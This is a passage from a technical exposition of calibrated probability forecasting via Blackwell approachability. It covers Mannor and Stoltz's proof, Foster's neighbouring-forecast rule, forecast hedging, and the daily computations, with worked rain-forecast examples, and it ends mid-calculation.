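Blackwell's second condition concerns how a player would reply to an opponent whose mixed strategy is known. A forecaster who knows the chance of rain would simply announce it. Mannor and Stoltz used this in 2010 to prove in about ten lines that calibration is possible, with most of those lines spent choosing the payoff and the target set. Their proof covers any finite number of outcomes. Foster had already derived calibration from Blackwell's theorem in 1999, but only for two outcomes. Abernethy and colleagues found a similar proof for two outcomes at about the same time as Mannor and Stoltz.

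### The payoff and the target set

Suppose there are $A$ possible outcomes, such as dry, rain and snow. A forecast is a list of $A$ probabilities that add up to 1. We write the outcome $a$ as a list $\delta_a$ with a 1 in position $a$ and zeros elsewhere. The forecaster chooses from a grid of $N$ forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_N$, spaced so that every possible forecast is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. We can measure the distance between two lists by summing the absolute differences between their entries, though the proof works with any norm.

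The payoff is a long vector made of $N$ blocks, one for each forecast on the grid. If the forecaster announces $p_k$ and the outcome is $a$, the payoff is

$$m(k,a) = (0,\dots,0,\;p_k-\delta_a,\;0,\dots,0),$$

with the difference in block $k$. For example, if the forecast is 50% dry, 30% rain and 20% snow, and it rains, the block for that forecast is $(0.5, -0.7, 0.2)$ and all other blocks are zero.

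After $T$ days, block $k$ of the average payoff is the difference between $p_k$ and the actual frequencies on the days with that forecast, multiplied by the share of days on which the forecaster used it. The sizes of the blocks therefore add up to the calibration error, and the target is the set of vectors for which this sum is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$C = \Bigl\{x : \sum_{k=1}^N \|x_k\| \le \varepsilon\Bigr\}.$$

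This set is closed and convex. A forecaster is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if the average payoff approaches it.

If the only outcomes are rain and dry, the two entries in a block are equal and opposite, so one number per block is enough. On the grid of 0.25 and 0.75, the payoffs are:

| Forecast | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (−0.75, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| 0.75 | (0, −0.25) | (0, 0.75) |

The ten-day record from the first section has an average payoff of $(-0.25, 0.30)$. The absolute values of the two coordinates add up to 0.55, which is the record's calibration error. Every probability is within 0.25 of a grid point, so the target is a diamond with corners 0.25 from the origin.

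### The proof

Suppose the opponent chooses today's outcome with known probabilities $q$. Some grid forecast $p_k$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $q$, and the forecaster announces it. The expected payoff then has only one non-zero block, $p_k-q$, whose size is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected payoff is in $C$. Since the forecaster has such a reply to every $q$, Blackwell's theorem implies that $C$ is approachable, so an $\varepsilon$-calibrated forecaster exists.

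Hart also rounds a known probability to the grid in his minimax proof, but he has to consider the adversary's strategy for the whole game and bound the effect of luck over many days. Here $q$ concerns a single day, and Blackwell's theorem accounts for both luck and repetition.

The target cannot be smaller on the midpoint grid, because if it rains every day, the error is at least $1/(2N)$, as in the first section.

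In the real game the forecaster does not know $q$, so uses Blackwell's projection condition. For the ten-day record, the point of the diamond closest to the average $(-0.25, 0.30)$ is $(-0.10, 0.15)$. The condition requires the expected payoff $(x,y)$ to satisfy $y-x\le0.25$, whatever the weather. If the forecaster announces 0.25 with probability $w$, then $y-x$ is $w-0.25$ if it rains and $0.75-w$ if it stays dry. Both are at most 0.25 only if $w=\frac12$, so on day 11 the forecaster tosses a fair coin. Fudenberg and Levine's game and the balance equations gave 0.623 and $2/3$ for the same record. For larger grids, the forecaster can find a suitable mixture by linear programming.

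### Why each forecast has its own block

Mannor and Stoltz point out that the forecaster cannot simply announce 0.5, the mean of the two forecasts, instead of tossing a coin between 0.25 and 0.75. The past record determines the mean, so the forecaster would be following a deterministic rule, which the adversary can defeat. Rounding the mean to the grid has the same problem.

The blocks show where the two options differ. Add 0.5 to the grid as a middle entry, and suppose it rains with probability $q$. The expected payoffs are

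$$\bigl(\tfrac12(0.25-q),\;0,\;\tfrac12(0.75-q)\bigr) \quad\text{for the coin toss,}\qquad (0,\;0.5-q,\;0)\quad\text{for announcing 0.5.}$$

The entries add up to $0.5-q$ in both cases, but they fall in different blocks. The coin toss affects the two blocks that contain the past errors. Announcing 0.5 leaves those errors unchanged and uses a new block, where the adversary can build up another error.

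If the payoff were just the forecast minus the outcome, without blocks, the coin toss and its mean would be equivalent and the forecaster would not need to randomise. Copying the previous outcome would be enough, as in the diagonal game of the last section, with a forecast of 1 after a rainy day and 0 after a dry one. But if rainy and dry days alternated, every forecast after the first would be completely wrong.

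### How fast the error approaches ε

The last section showed that the expected distance to an approachable set is at most $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest squared distance between a payoff and a nearest point of the target. For rain and dry weather on the midpoint grid, no payoff is longer than $1-1/(2N)$, and no point of the target is further than $\varepsilon = 1/(2N)$ from the origin, so $\kappa \le 1$. The expected distance is therefore at most $1/\sqrt T$, however fine the grid.

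This is the ordinary Euclidean distance, whereas the calibration error adds up the absolute values of all $N$ blocks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum is at most $\sqrt N$ times the Euclidean length. The expected calibration error is therefore at most

$$\frac1{2N}+\sqrt{\frac NT}.$$

The second term is twice as large as in Hart's bound. With $N=10$, the new bound guarantees an expected error of at most 0.1 after 4,000 days instead of 1,000, but the forecaster now has a definite rule for choosing each day's mixture.

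Mannor and Stoltz give a bound that holds with high probability for any number of outcomes. The payoff vector has $A\times N$ entries. A grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(A-1)}$ forecasts, because once $A-1$ of the probabilities are fixed, so is the last. For any given $T$, the calibration error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\varepsilon + c\,\sqrt{\frac{A\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{A-1}\,T}},$$

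where $c$ is a constant. High confidence is cheap. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the second term by only $\sqrt2$.

The two terms are of the same order when $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-1/(A+1)}$, and so is the average error, up to logarithms. For two outcomes, this is the familiar $T^{-1/3}$. Each additional outcome makes the rate worse. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 days with two outcomes, 10,000 with three and $10^{11}$ with ten.

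If the grid stays fixed, the error in excess of $\varepsilon$ falls like $1/\sqrt T$. Gupta and Ramdas prove that no forecaster can guarantee a faster rate against every adversary, even with two outcomes. Their proof uses a theorem by Shie Mannor and Vianney Perchet about targets for which the player must sometimes randomise to meet Blackwell's condition, as on day 11 above.

### From ε-calibrated to calibrated

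A fixed grid leaves a rounding error, so Mannor and Stoltz divide time into periods and use a finer grid in each. Period $r$ lasts $2^r$ days and uses $\varepsilon_r = 2^{-r/(A+1)}$. For two outcomes, some of the periods are:

| Period | Days | $\varepsilon_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 64 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 512 | 1/8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1/16 |

Restarting Hart's strategies in a similar way makes the expected error vanish. Mannor and Stoltz prove the stronger result that the error vanishes with probability one.

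They also have to define calibration independently of any particular grid, since the grid keeps changing. For any set of forecasts, such as all those between 60% and 65% rain, they sum the differences between forecast and outcome over the days when the forecast was in that set, then divide by $T$. The result must tend to zero, even if a critic picks the worst set after seeing the record. This is nearly as strict as the usual calibration error, because a critic can pick all the forecasts that were too high or all those that were too low, and with two outcomes one of these sets accounts for at least half the error.

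The proof has three steps:

1. The cumulative error is at most the sum of the errors in the separate periods. Apart from logarithms, period $r$ contributes at most about $2^r\varepsilon_r = 2^{rA/(A+1)}$. The bound for an unfinished period is smaller than for a complete one.
2. These contributions grow geometrically, so their sum is of the same order as the last one. Dividing by $T$ gives an average error of order $T^{-1/(A+1)}\sqrt{\ln T}$.
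3. For each $T$, the high-probability bound is applied to period $r$ with a failure probability of $1/(2^rT^2)$. These add up to at most $1/T^2$, and the sum of $1/T^2$ over all $T$ is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the bound on the total error then fails only finitely many times, with probability one.

The bound therefore holds on every day after some point, and how soon that point comes depends on the forecaster's luck. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how long the forecasting will last.

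### Many possible outcomes

The exponent $-1/(A+1)$ makes the method impractical for more than a few outcomes. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, note that until recently every known method needed a number of days exponential in the number of outcomes. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, gave the first method that avoids this. It needs roughly $A^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ days, which is polynomial in $A$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Peng also proved that the exponent of $A$ must grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, at least in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ up to smaller logarithmic factors, so no method can be polynomial in both $A$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

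Fishelson and Mohri's *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (October 2026) reduced the requirement to $A^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ days with a much simpler method that uses no fixed grid or minimax problem. At the end of each day, the forecaster stores a weighted average of all outcomes so far, with weights proportional to $1, \frac13, \frac15, \dots$ going back in time. The forecaster then draws the next forecast at random from the stored averages, with probabilities in the same proportions.

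Suppose the first three days are rainy, dry and rainy. The stored averages are 1, 0.25 and about 0.78. On day 4 the forecaster announces 0.78 with probability 0.65, 0.25 with probability 0.22, and 1 with probability 0.13.

Each stored average summarises the outcomes before a certain day, and the forecaster uses it only after that day. The average is well calibrated if the weather on the later days resembles the weather that went into it. An adversary can make the weather before and after that day quite different, but Fishelson and Mohri prove that the sum of these differences over all the stored averages grows more slowly than $T$. They count each day towards all the possible forecasts in proportion to their probabilities. The same rates hold for the expected error if each day counts only towards the forecast drawn.

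The older method has a much better guarantee when there are few outcomes. With two outcomes, such as rain and dry weather, its bound on the average error falls like $T^{-1/3}$, while the new method's bound falls only like $1/\log T$. The new method is better when there are many outcomes and moderate accuracy is enough.

### Other requirements

Approachability can also handle requirements other than ordinary calibration. Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, express several of them as payoffs whose average should tend to zero:

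| Requirement | One entry of the payoff |
|---|---|
| Quantiles: the temperature is below the forecast median on half the days, and similarly for other quantiles | 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast's $q$-quantile and 0 otherwise, minus $q$ |
| Moments: the average forecast mean and mean square match the data | the forecast's expected value of $y$ or $y^2$, minus the actual value |
| Decisions: the forecasts do not make an action look better or worse than it is | the action's expected utility under the forecast, minus its actual utility |

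The payoff must be bounded, average zero if the outcome is drawn from the forecast distribution, and change continuously with the forecast. If $B$ is the largest possible squared length of a payoff, the squared length of the average payoff after $T$ days is then at most $B/T$.

The proof resembles that of Mannor and Stoltz, but needs no rounding. If the forecaster knew the distribution of today's outcome, announcing it would make the expected payoff zero. A minimax theorem for continuous functions then gives a single deterministic forecast that meets Blackwell's condition against every outcome. Ordinary calibration does not meet the continuity requirement, because a tiny change in the forecast can move a day from one group to another. Marx and colleagues avoid this by dividing such a day between neighbouring groups.

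A forecaster can combine several requirements by joining their payoffs into one longer vector. If $n$ requirements are scaled to have equal importance, the bound on each squared error is $n$ times as large, so four requirements double the bound on each error itself.

One can also require the forecasts' average loss to be no worse than an existing forecaster's, which allows the method to correct that forecaster's calibration without losing much accuracy. Marx and colleagues tested an approximate version, which has no calibration guarantee, on 1,000 forecasts each of Texas wind power and monthly sunspots. It reduced the quantile calibration error of all four forecasting models on both data sets, by about 13% to 92%. The percentage error of the models' point forecasts fell in two of the eight cases and rose by less than 13% in the others.

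*Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (2024) gives a method that corrects probability forecasts and can trade calibration error against accuracy. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) uses a version of approachability with several payoff functions at once.

### Using calibration to approach a set

Conversely, Perchet (2010), in *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring*, uses the existence of calibrated forecasters to prove Blackwell's theorem for convex sets. If the target meets the reply condition, the player can make calibrated forecasts of the opponent's actions and each day play the reply to that day's forecast. In the long run, the opponent's actual frequencies on the days with a given forecast are close to that forecast, so the average payoff on those days is close to the target. The overall average payoff is a weighted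 average of these averages, so it is also close to the target because the target is convex. The argument is not circular, since some proofs of calibration, including Hart's, do not use Blackwell's theorem.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2025) apply this strategy to prediction intervals, such as a range that should contain tomorrow's temperature 90% of the time. The first entry of their payoff is 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and the second is the length of the interval. The target is a rectangle that limits both the share of misses and the average length.

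Against an arbitrary adversary, their method guarantees the miss rate but puts no useful limit on the interval's length. The forecaster could get the same guarantee by giving the widest possible interval 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise. Principato and Stoltz instead use a calibrated forecaster to predict how far the outcome will be from a central estimate, and choose the shortest available interval whose predicted chance of a miss is at most 10%. If past and future errors in the central estimate are statistically interchangeable, the average length approaches that of the standard method for such data, apart from a possible small rounding effect. The forecaster does not need to know in advance whether the errors are interchangeable.

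## Foster's rule: choosing at random between two neighbouring forecasts

The forecaster in the last two sections finds each day's probabilities by solving a set of equations or a linear program. Foster's 1999 rule finds them with a search through the record and a division, and randomises only between neighbouring forecasts. At least four other proofs of calibration already existed. The proof for this rule, which Foster credits to Hart, is a short application of Blackwell's theorem.

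### Excess and deficit

Foster uses the midpoint grid and lets each forecast stand for a whole interval of probabilities. With $N$ forecasts, the $i$th interval runs from $(i-1)/N$ to $i/N$. On the grid of 0.25 and 0.75, for example, 0.25 stands for everything from 0 to 0.5. Let $n_i$ be the number of days with the $i$th forecast and $\bar a_i$ the frequency of rain on those days. The excess $E_i$ and the deficit $D_i$ are

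$$E_i=\frac{n_i}{T}\Bigl(\bar a_i-\frac iN\Bigr),\qquad D_i=\frac{n_i}{T}\Bigl(\frac{i-1}{N}-\bar a_i\Bigr).$$

The excess is positive if it rained too often for the interval, and the deficit is positive if it rained too rarely. They cannot both be positive. If neither is positive, the interval is in balance, as it is when the forecaster has not yet used its forecast.

In the ten-day record, the forecaster announced 0.25 on six days. The interval from 0 to 0.5 allows at most three rainy days out of six, but there were four. That is one extra rainy day out of ten, so the excess is 0.1. The forecaster announced 0.75 on the other four days. At least two of them should have been rainy, but none were, so the deficit is 0.2.

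A frequency outside its interval is $1/(2N)$ further from the midpoint than from the nearest end. The calibration error is therefore

$$K_T=\frac1{2N}+\sum_i\max(E_i,D_i),$$

which for the ten-day record is $0.25+0.1+0.2=0.55$, as before. If the positive excesses and deficits all shrink to zero, the error ends up at or below the rounding error $1/(2N)$.

### The rule

Each day the forecaster does the following:

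1. If some interval is in balance, announce its midpoint.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring intervals of which the lower, $i$, has an excess and the upper, $i+1$, has a deficit. Announce the midpoint of the lower one with probability $D_{i+1}/(E_i+D_{i+1})$ and the midpoint of the upper one with probability $E_i/(E_i+D_{i+1})$.

Step 2 always succeeds. The lowest interval never has a deficit, because it starts at 0 and it cannot rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the highest never has an excess, because it ends at 100%. So if no interval is in balance, the lowest has an excess and the highest has a deficit. Going up from the lowest, the forecaster eventually reaches the first interval with a deficit, and the one just below it has an excess.

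For example, suppose a forecaster with five possible forecasts has used each of them on 20 days.

| Forecast | Rainy days that fit the interval | Actual rainy days | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 4 | 7 | excess 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 4 to 8 | 10 | excess 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 8 to 12 | 7 | deficit 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 12 to 16 | 17 | excess 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 16 to 20 | 13 | deficit 0.03 |

The first suitable pair is 0.3 and 0.5. The forecaster announces 0.3 with probability $1/3$ and 0.5 with probability $2/3$, so the forecast with the larger imbalance gets the smaller probability. The pair 0.7 and 0.9 would also work, with probabilities $3/4$ and $1/4$.

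The rule printed in Foster's paper finds the same pair of intervals, but draws between the upper one and the next one above it. For the ten-day record, this would mean drawing between 0.75 and a forecast of 1.25. The paper's proof requires the draw to be between the two intervals of the pair, as in step 2 above. Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical calibration*, pointed out the apparent misprint and gave the corrected rule. The journal version of Carvajal's paper has a misprint in the formula for the probabilities, which a footnote in the online repository version corrects.

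### Why the imbalances shrink

Foster applies Blackwell's theorem to a payoff vector with $2N$ entries, one for the deficit and one for the excess of each interval. If the forecaster announces the midpoint of interval $i$ and the outcome is $a$, that interval's deficit entry is $\frac{i-1}N-a$, its excess entry is $a-\frac iN$, and all other entries are zero. The average payoff vector then contains all the deficits and excesses, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry, as it was for regrets.

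For this target, Blackwell's condition involves only the positive entries of the average. Multiply each of them by the expected change in that entry today, and the products must add up to zero or less, whatever the weather. If the forecaster announces the midpoint of an interval in balance, there is nothing to check, since neither of its entries is positive. In step 2, let $w_i$ and $w_{i+1}$ be the probabilities of the two forecasts. The sum is

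$$w_iE_i\Bigl(a-\frac iN\Bigr)+w_{i+1}D_{i+1}\Bigl(\frac iN-a\Bigr)=\bigl(w_iE_i-w_{i+1}D_{i+1}\bigr)\Bigl(a-\frac iN\Bigr).$$

The lower interval's excess and the upper interval's deficit are both measured from their shared boundary $i/N$, so today's weather would change them by equal and opposite amounts. The forecaster's probabilities make $w_iE_i=w_{i+1}D_{i+1}$, so the sum is zero whether or not it rains.

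For the ten-day record, the shared boundary is 0.5, and the rule announces 0.25 with probability $0.2/(0.1+0.2)=2/3$.

| Forecast | Probability | Imbalance | Product if it rains | Product if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2/3 | excess 0.1 | 2/3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.033 | 2/3 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.033 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | deficit 0.2 | 1/3 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.033 | 1/3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.033 |
| Sum | | | **0** | **0** |

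If we count the imbalances in days, the expected sum of the squares of the positive ones grows by less than 1 a day. At most $N$ of them are positive at any time, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their expected total after $T$ days is at most $\sqrt{NT}$. This gives

$$\mathbb E[K_T]\le\frac1{2N}+\sqrt{\frac NT},$$

the same bound as in the last section.

The balance equations also gave 0.25 a probability of $2/3$. On a grid with two forecasts the two methods are identical, because the regret for not replacing a forecast with the next one up is $2T/N$ times its excess, and the regret for not replacing it with the next one down is $2T/N$ times its deficit. With more forecasts, Foster's rule doesn't use the regrets between forecasts that are further apart. In the random walk described earlier, this means the token can move only to a neighbouring forecast. It can only go up from the lower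 forecast of the pair and only go down from the upper one, so it never leaves the pair.

### Hiding the last digit

Suppose the grid has 100 entries, 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. On a day when Foster's forecaster has to randomise, the two candidates might be 0.695 and 0.705. The forecaster can tell everyone in advance that the forecast will be about 70%, and an adversary who knows the method can work this out anyway. Foster writes that the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast". Foster and Hart call such a method almost deterministic. The difference between the two numbers doesn't matter to most people who use the forecast.

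The choice between the two neighbouring forecasts greatly affects the calibration error, which puts days with 0.695 and days with 0.705 into separate groups. As in the earlier coin toss between 0.4 and 0.6, an adversary who saw the draw could make it rain on every day with the lower forecast and on none with the higher one. The lower forecast would then be off by about 0.3 and the higher one by about 0.7. The random draw prevents this as long as the adversary has to choose the weather before it.

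Gupta and Ramdas eliminated the random draw by changing how the forecasts are scored. On a day when Foster's rule would randomise, their forecaster announces both numbers, and the day counts towards whichever is closer to the outcome. A rainy day counts towards the upper forecast and reduces its deficit, while a dry day counts towards the lower forecast and reduces its excess. Either way an existing imbalance gets smaller, so no imbalance ever exceeds one day, and the calibration error is at most $1/(2N)+N/T$ on every sequence. With ten forecasts and 1,000 days, this bound is 0.06, compared with 0.15 for Foster's rule.

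The two forecasts must be neighbours, because a forecaster who could announce both 0 and 1 every day would get a perfect score. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a narrow range such as "69.5% to 70.5%" is about as useful to the public as a single number. But the forecaster still gains from the more lenient scoring, because the outcome determines which end of the range counts.

### Forecast hedging

Foster and Hart (2021) use an idea they call forecast hedging to explain why rules of this kind work. The forecaster chooses today's forecast so that its error will tend to offset past errors, much as an investor buys one asset to offset the risk of another.

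Recall that the gap $G(d)$ is the number of rainy days on which the forecaster announced $d$, minus the number that those forecasts implied. Let $S$ be the sum of the squares of all the gaps. If today's forecast is $c$ and the outcome is $a$, only the gap at $c$ changes, and $S$ changes by

$$2\,G(c)(a-c)+(a-c)^2.$$

The second term is at most 1 each day, so over $T$ days it adds at most $T$ to $S$. This is negligible because $S$ can grow like $T^2$ if the forecasts are badly calibrated. The first term is negative when today's error $a-c$ has the opposite sign to the gap at $c$. The forecaster therefore tries to keep the expected value of this term at zero or less, or at least small, for both kinds of weather.

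If some forecast has a gap of zero, announcing it makes the first term zero. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts $c_1<c_2$, the lower with a positive gap and the upper with a negative one, and draws between them. The forecast with the larger gap gets the smaller chance, in such a proportion that $p_1G(c_1)$ and $p_2G(c_2)$ cancel, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two chances. The expected value of $G(c)(a-c)$ is then

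$$p_1G(c_1)\,(c_2-c_1),$$

which doesn't depend on the weather and is small if the grid is fine. In Foster's rule the corresponding sum is exactly zero, because it measures both imbalances from a shared boundary. Here each error is measured from the forecast itself, and the two forecasts are a small distance apart.

This simple version guarantees a calibration error of order $1/\sqrt N$ in the long run. Foster and Hart reduce this to $1/(2N)$ by replacing the gap with the average error, $e(d)=\bar a(d)-d$, which does not grow with the number of days.

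### The 2021 procedure

Foster and Hart use the grid $0,1/N,2/N,\dots,1$. Each day the forecaster goes through these steps:

1. Calculate the error $e(d)$ of each forecast, counting it as zero if the forecaster has never used $d$.
2. If some forecast has an error of zero, announce it.
3. Otherwise, find the lowest forecast with a negative error, $c_2$, and the one just below it, $c_1$, which has a positive error.
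4. Announce $c_1$ with probability $|e(c_2)|/(|e(c_1)|+|e(c_2)|)$, and $c_2$ otherwise.

Step 3 works because the frequency of rain cannot be below 0 or above 1. If no error is zero, the error of the forecast 0 must be positive and that of the forecast 1 negative, so the sign must change between two neighbouring forecasts. The forecaster spends the first $N+1$ days trying each forecast once.

To see why the errors stay small, take the sum of $n(d)\,e(d)^2$ over the grid, which is $T$ times the squared calibration error $Q_T$. If the forecaster announces $c$, which it has used $n$ times before, this sum changes by

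$$2e(c)(a-c)-e(c)^2+\frac{(a-\bar a(c))^2}{n+1}.$$

The last term is the luck term from Foster and Hart's version of the one-day game, and over $T$ days it adds at most $(N+1)(1+\ln T)$. For the rest, let $m$ be the point halfway between $c_1$ and $c_2$, and write $a-c$ as $(a-m)+(m-c)$. The part with $a-m$ has an expected value of zero, because the probabilities in step 4 make the expected value of $e(c)$ zero. Since $m$ is $1/(2N)$ away from both forecasts, what remains is

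$$\frac{|e(c)|}{N}-e(c)^2,$$

and this is never more than $1/(4N^2)$, whatever the size of the error. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[Q_T]\le\frac1{4N^2}+\frac{(N+1)(1+\ln T)}{T}.$$

In the long run, the expected calibration error is at most $1/(2N)$, and Foster and Hart show that this bound also holds with probability one. No method can guarantee a smaller error on this grid, because if it rains each day with probability $1/(2N)$, every forecast on the grid is at least $1/(2N)$ from the true probability.

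They describe the procedure as simpler than any earlier one, including Foster's. The forecaster compares each frequency with a single number instead of the two ends of an interval, but it probably has to randomise more often, because a frequency is much more likely to fall inside an interval than to match a forecast exactly.

The ten-day record's grid does not include 0 and 1, but its errors, $+0.417$ and $-0.75$, have the right signs for step 4. The methods described so far give these probabilities for day 11:

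| Method | Probability of announcing 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Approaching Mannor and Stoltz's target set | 0.5 |
| Forecast hedging with gaps | 0.545 |
| Fudenberg and Levine's one-day game | 0.623 |
| Forecast hedging with average errors | 0.643 |
| Foster's rule and the balance equations | 0.667 |

All of them offset the same two errors, but they measure the size of the errors differently.

### Backcasting

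None of these calculations predicts whether it will rain. Foster and Hart consider "forecasting" a misnomer and suggest "backcasting", because the forecaster is only making up for past calibration errors. In slides from 2022, they nickname the result the "Politicians' Lemma". Carvajal similarly notes that Foster's algorithm reacts to the past without learning anything from it about the future.

In the record with five forecasts, Foster's rule allows the forecaster to choose at random from the pair 0.3 and 0.5 or from the pair 0.7 and 0.9. With the same information on the same morning, the forecaster may therefore call rain fairly unlikely or very likely, and the guarantee of calibration holds in both cases.

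A method of this kind can look like prediction when it only corrects past errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with a forecaster whose average forecast only has to match the overall frequency of rain. If it has rained more often than the forecasts implied, the forecaster announces 1 to make up the difference, and otherwise announces 0. From the second day on, this is the copying rule from the last section, which repeats the previous day's weather, so an observer might think the forecaster expects the weather to persist. The term "defensive forecasting" comes from a 2005 paper by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer, who developed this approach for a wide range of scores.

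Perdomo and Recht also use Foster's random choice between two neighbouring forecasts to predict quantiles, such as a temperature that the next day's maximum has a 90% chance of staying below. The forecaster finds two nearby temperatures at which the past errors have opposite signs, then picks one at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel on average. This fails only if the actual maximum lands between the two. The method therefore requires the adversary to choose the maximum at random from a distribution that does not put too much probability on any narrow range.

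Foster and Hart suggest that the simplicity of hedging may help explain why so many forecasters, such as FiveThirtyEight, are well calibrated on yes-or-no events. They propose checking whether these forecasters' current errors tend to offset their earlier ones, but do not claim that the forecasters hedge deliberately.

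## What the forecaster has to compute each day

Every method of calibration produces a set of probabilities for today's forecast, but the methods differ in how they compute it. Foster recommended his 1999 rule because it "doesn't require a matrix inversion", while Mannor and Stoltz solve a linear program each day, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear constraints.

### One program for the whole game

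The linear program for Hart's minimax proof covers all the days at once and has one variable for each complete plan. In Foster and Vohra's version, a plan for $t$ days must choose a forecast for each of $2^t-1$ possible weather histories, so a forecaster with $k+1$ possible forecasts has $(k+1)^{2^t-1}$ plans.

With two forecasts and two days there are $2^3 = 8$ plans, against four sequences of weather. The program chooses probabilities for the plans so that the largest of the four expected calibration errors is as small as possible. On the grid of 0.25 and 0.75, a solution uses four plans:

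| Day 1 | Day 2 after a dry day | Day 2 after rain | Probability | Error if dry, dry | Dry, rain | Rain, dry | Rain, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected error | | | | **0.417** | **0.417** | **0.417** | **0.417** |

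No lottery over plans can guarantee an expected error below 0.417, because the adversary can force that error by choosing two dry days or two rainy days with probability 1/3 each, and dry then rainy or rainy then dry with probability 1/6 each.

A third day raises the number of plans to 128, and for ten days the number has 308 digits. Working backwards from the last day helps, because the final error depends only on how many rainy and dry days each forecast has had. But with ten forecasts and 1,000 days, there are still about $10^{40}$ possible sets of counts.

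### Solving the balance equations

Foster and Vohra's 1998 method needs a system of linear equations, with one unknown probability for each grid entry. Take the record from the last section in which the forecaster used each of five forecasts on 20 days, with 7, 10, 7, 17 and 13 rainy days. The positive regrets are:

| Forecast | Better replacements and their regrets |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 (1.2), 0.5 (0.8) |
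| 0.3 | 0.5 (0.8) |
| 0.5 | 0.3 (0.4) |
| 0.7 | 0.9 (0.4) |
| 0.9 | 0.7 (1.2), 0.5 (0.8) |

Setting the flow out of each forecast equal to the flow into it gives five equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
2w_{0.1} &= 0\\
0.8w_{0.3} &= 1.2w_{0.1}+0.4w_{0.5}\\
0.4w_{0.5} &= 0.8w_{0.1}+0.8w_{0.3}+0.8w_{0.9}\\
0.4w_{0.7} &= 1.2w_{0.9}\\
2w_{0.9} &= 0.4w_{0.7}
\end{aligned}$$

One of the balance equations is redundant, because whatever flows out of one forecast flows into another. The forecaster replaces it with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and can then solve the system by inverting its matrix. Foster's rule avoids this inversion. Here the last two equations make $w_{0.7}$ and $w_{0.9}$ zero, the first makes $w_{0.1}$ zero, and the rest give $w_{0.3}=1/3$ and $w_{0.5}=2/3$. Foster's rule gave the same answer, but it also allows the pair 0.7 and 0.9, which does not solve the balance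 equations.

A linear programming solver can also solve the equations, with the added condition that no probability is negative. The solver doesn't have to minimise anything, because any solution works.

With $N$ forecasts, Gaussian elimination takes on the order of $N^3$ steps. But each day's weather changes only the regrets for the forecast announced that day, so the forecaster can usually update the previous day's inverse matrix in about $N^2$ steps. Accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires a grid of about $1/\varepsilon$ forecasts, so this agrees with Mannor and Stoltz's estimate of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps a day.

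### The daily linear program

Fudenberg and Levine's one-day games are linear programs, and so is the second half of Mannor and Stoltz's daily procedure. In the first half, the forecaster finds the point $\pi$ of the target set closest to the average payoff $\bar m$. If the target set limits the sum of the coordinates' absolute values to $\varepsilon$, the forecaster moves every coordinate of $\bar m$ towards zero by the same amount $\mu$, stopping at zero, until the absolute values add up to $\varepsilon$. For the ten-day record, $\bar m=(-0.25, 0.30)$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, so a shift of $\mu=0.15$ gives $\pi=(-0.10, 0.15)$. On larger grids, the forecaster finds $\mu$ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

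Let $\psi_k$ be the probability of announcing the $k$th forecast, and let

$$\gamma_{k,a}=(\bar m-\pi)\cdot m(k,a)$$

measure how far that forecast would push the average in the wrong direction if the outcome were $a$. The linear program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_k \psi_k\,\gamma_{k,a}\le v\quad\text{for every outcome } a,\\
& \textstyle\sum_k\psi_k=1,\qquad \psi_k\ge 0\quad\text{for every } k.
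\end{aligned}$$

The variables are the $N$ probabilities and $v$, the largest expected push over all outcomes. Blackwell's projection condition requires $v$ to be at most $(\bar m-\pi)\cdot\pi$, and his theorem guarantees that the minimum value of $v$ satisfies this condition.

For the ten-day record, $\bar m-\pi=(-0.15, 0.15)$, which gives these coefficients:

| Forecast | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
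| 0.25 | 0.1125 | −0.0375 |
| 0.75 | −0.0375 | 0.1125 |

If $w$ is the probability of announcing 0.25, the two constraints are

$$0.15w-0.0375\le v,\qquad 0.1125-0.15w\le v.$$

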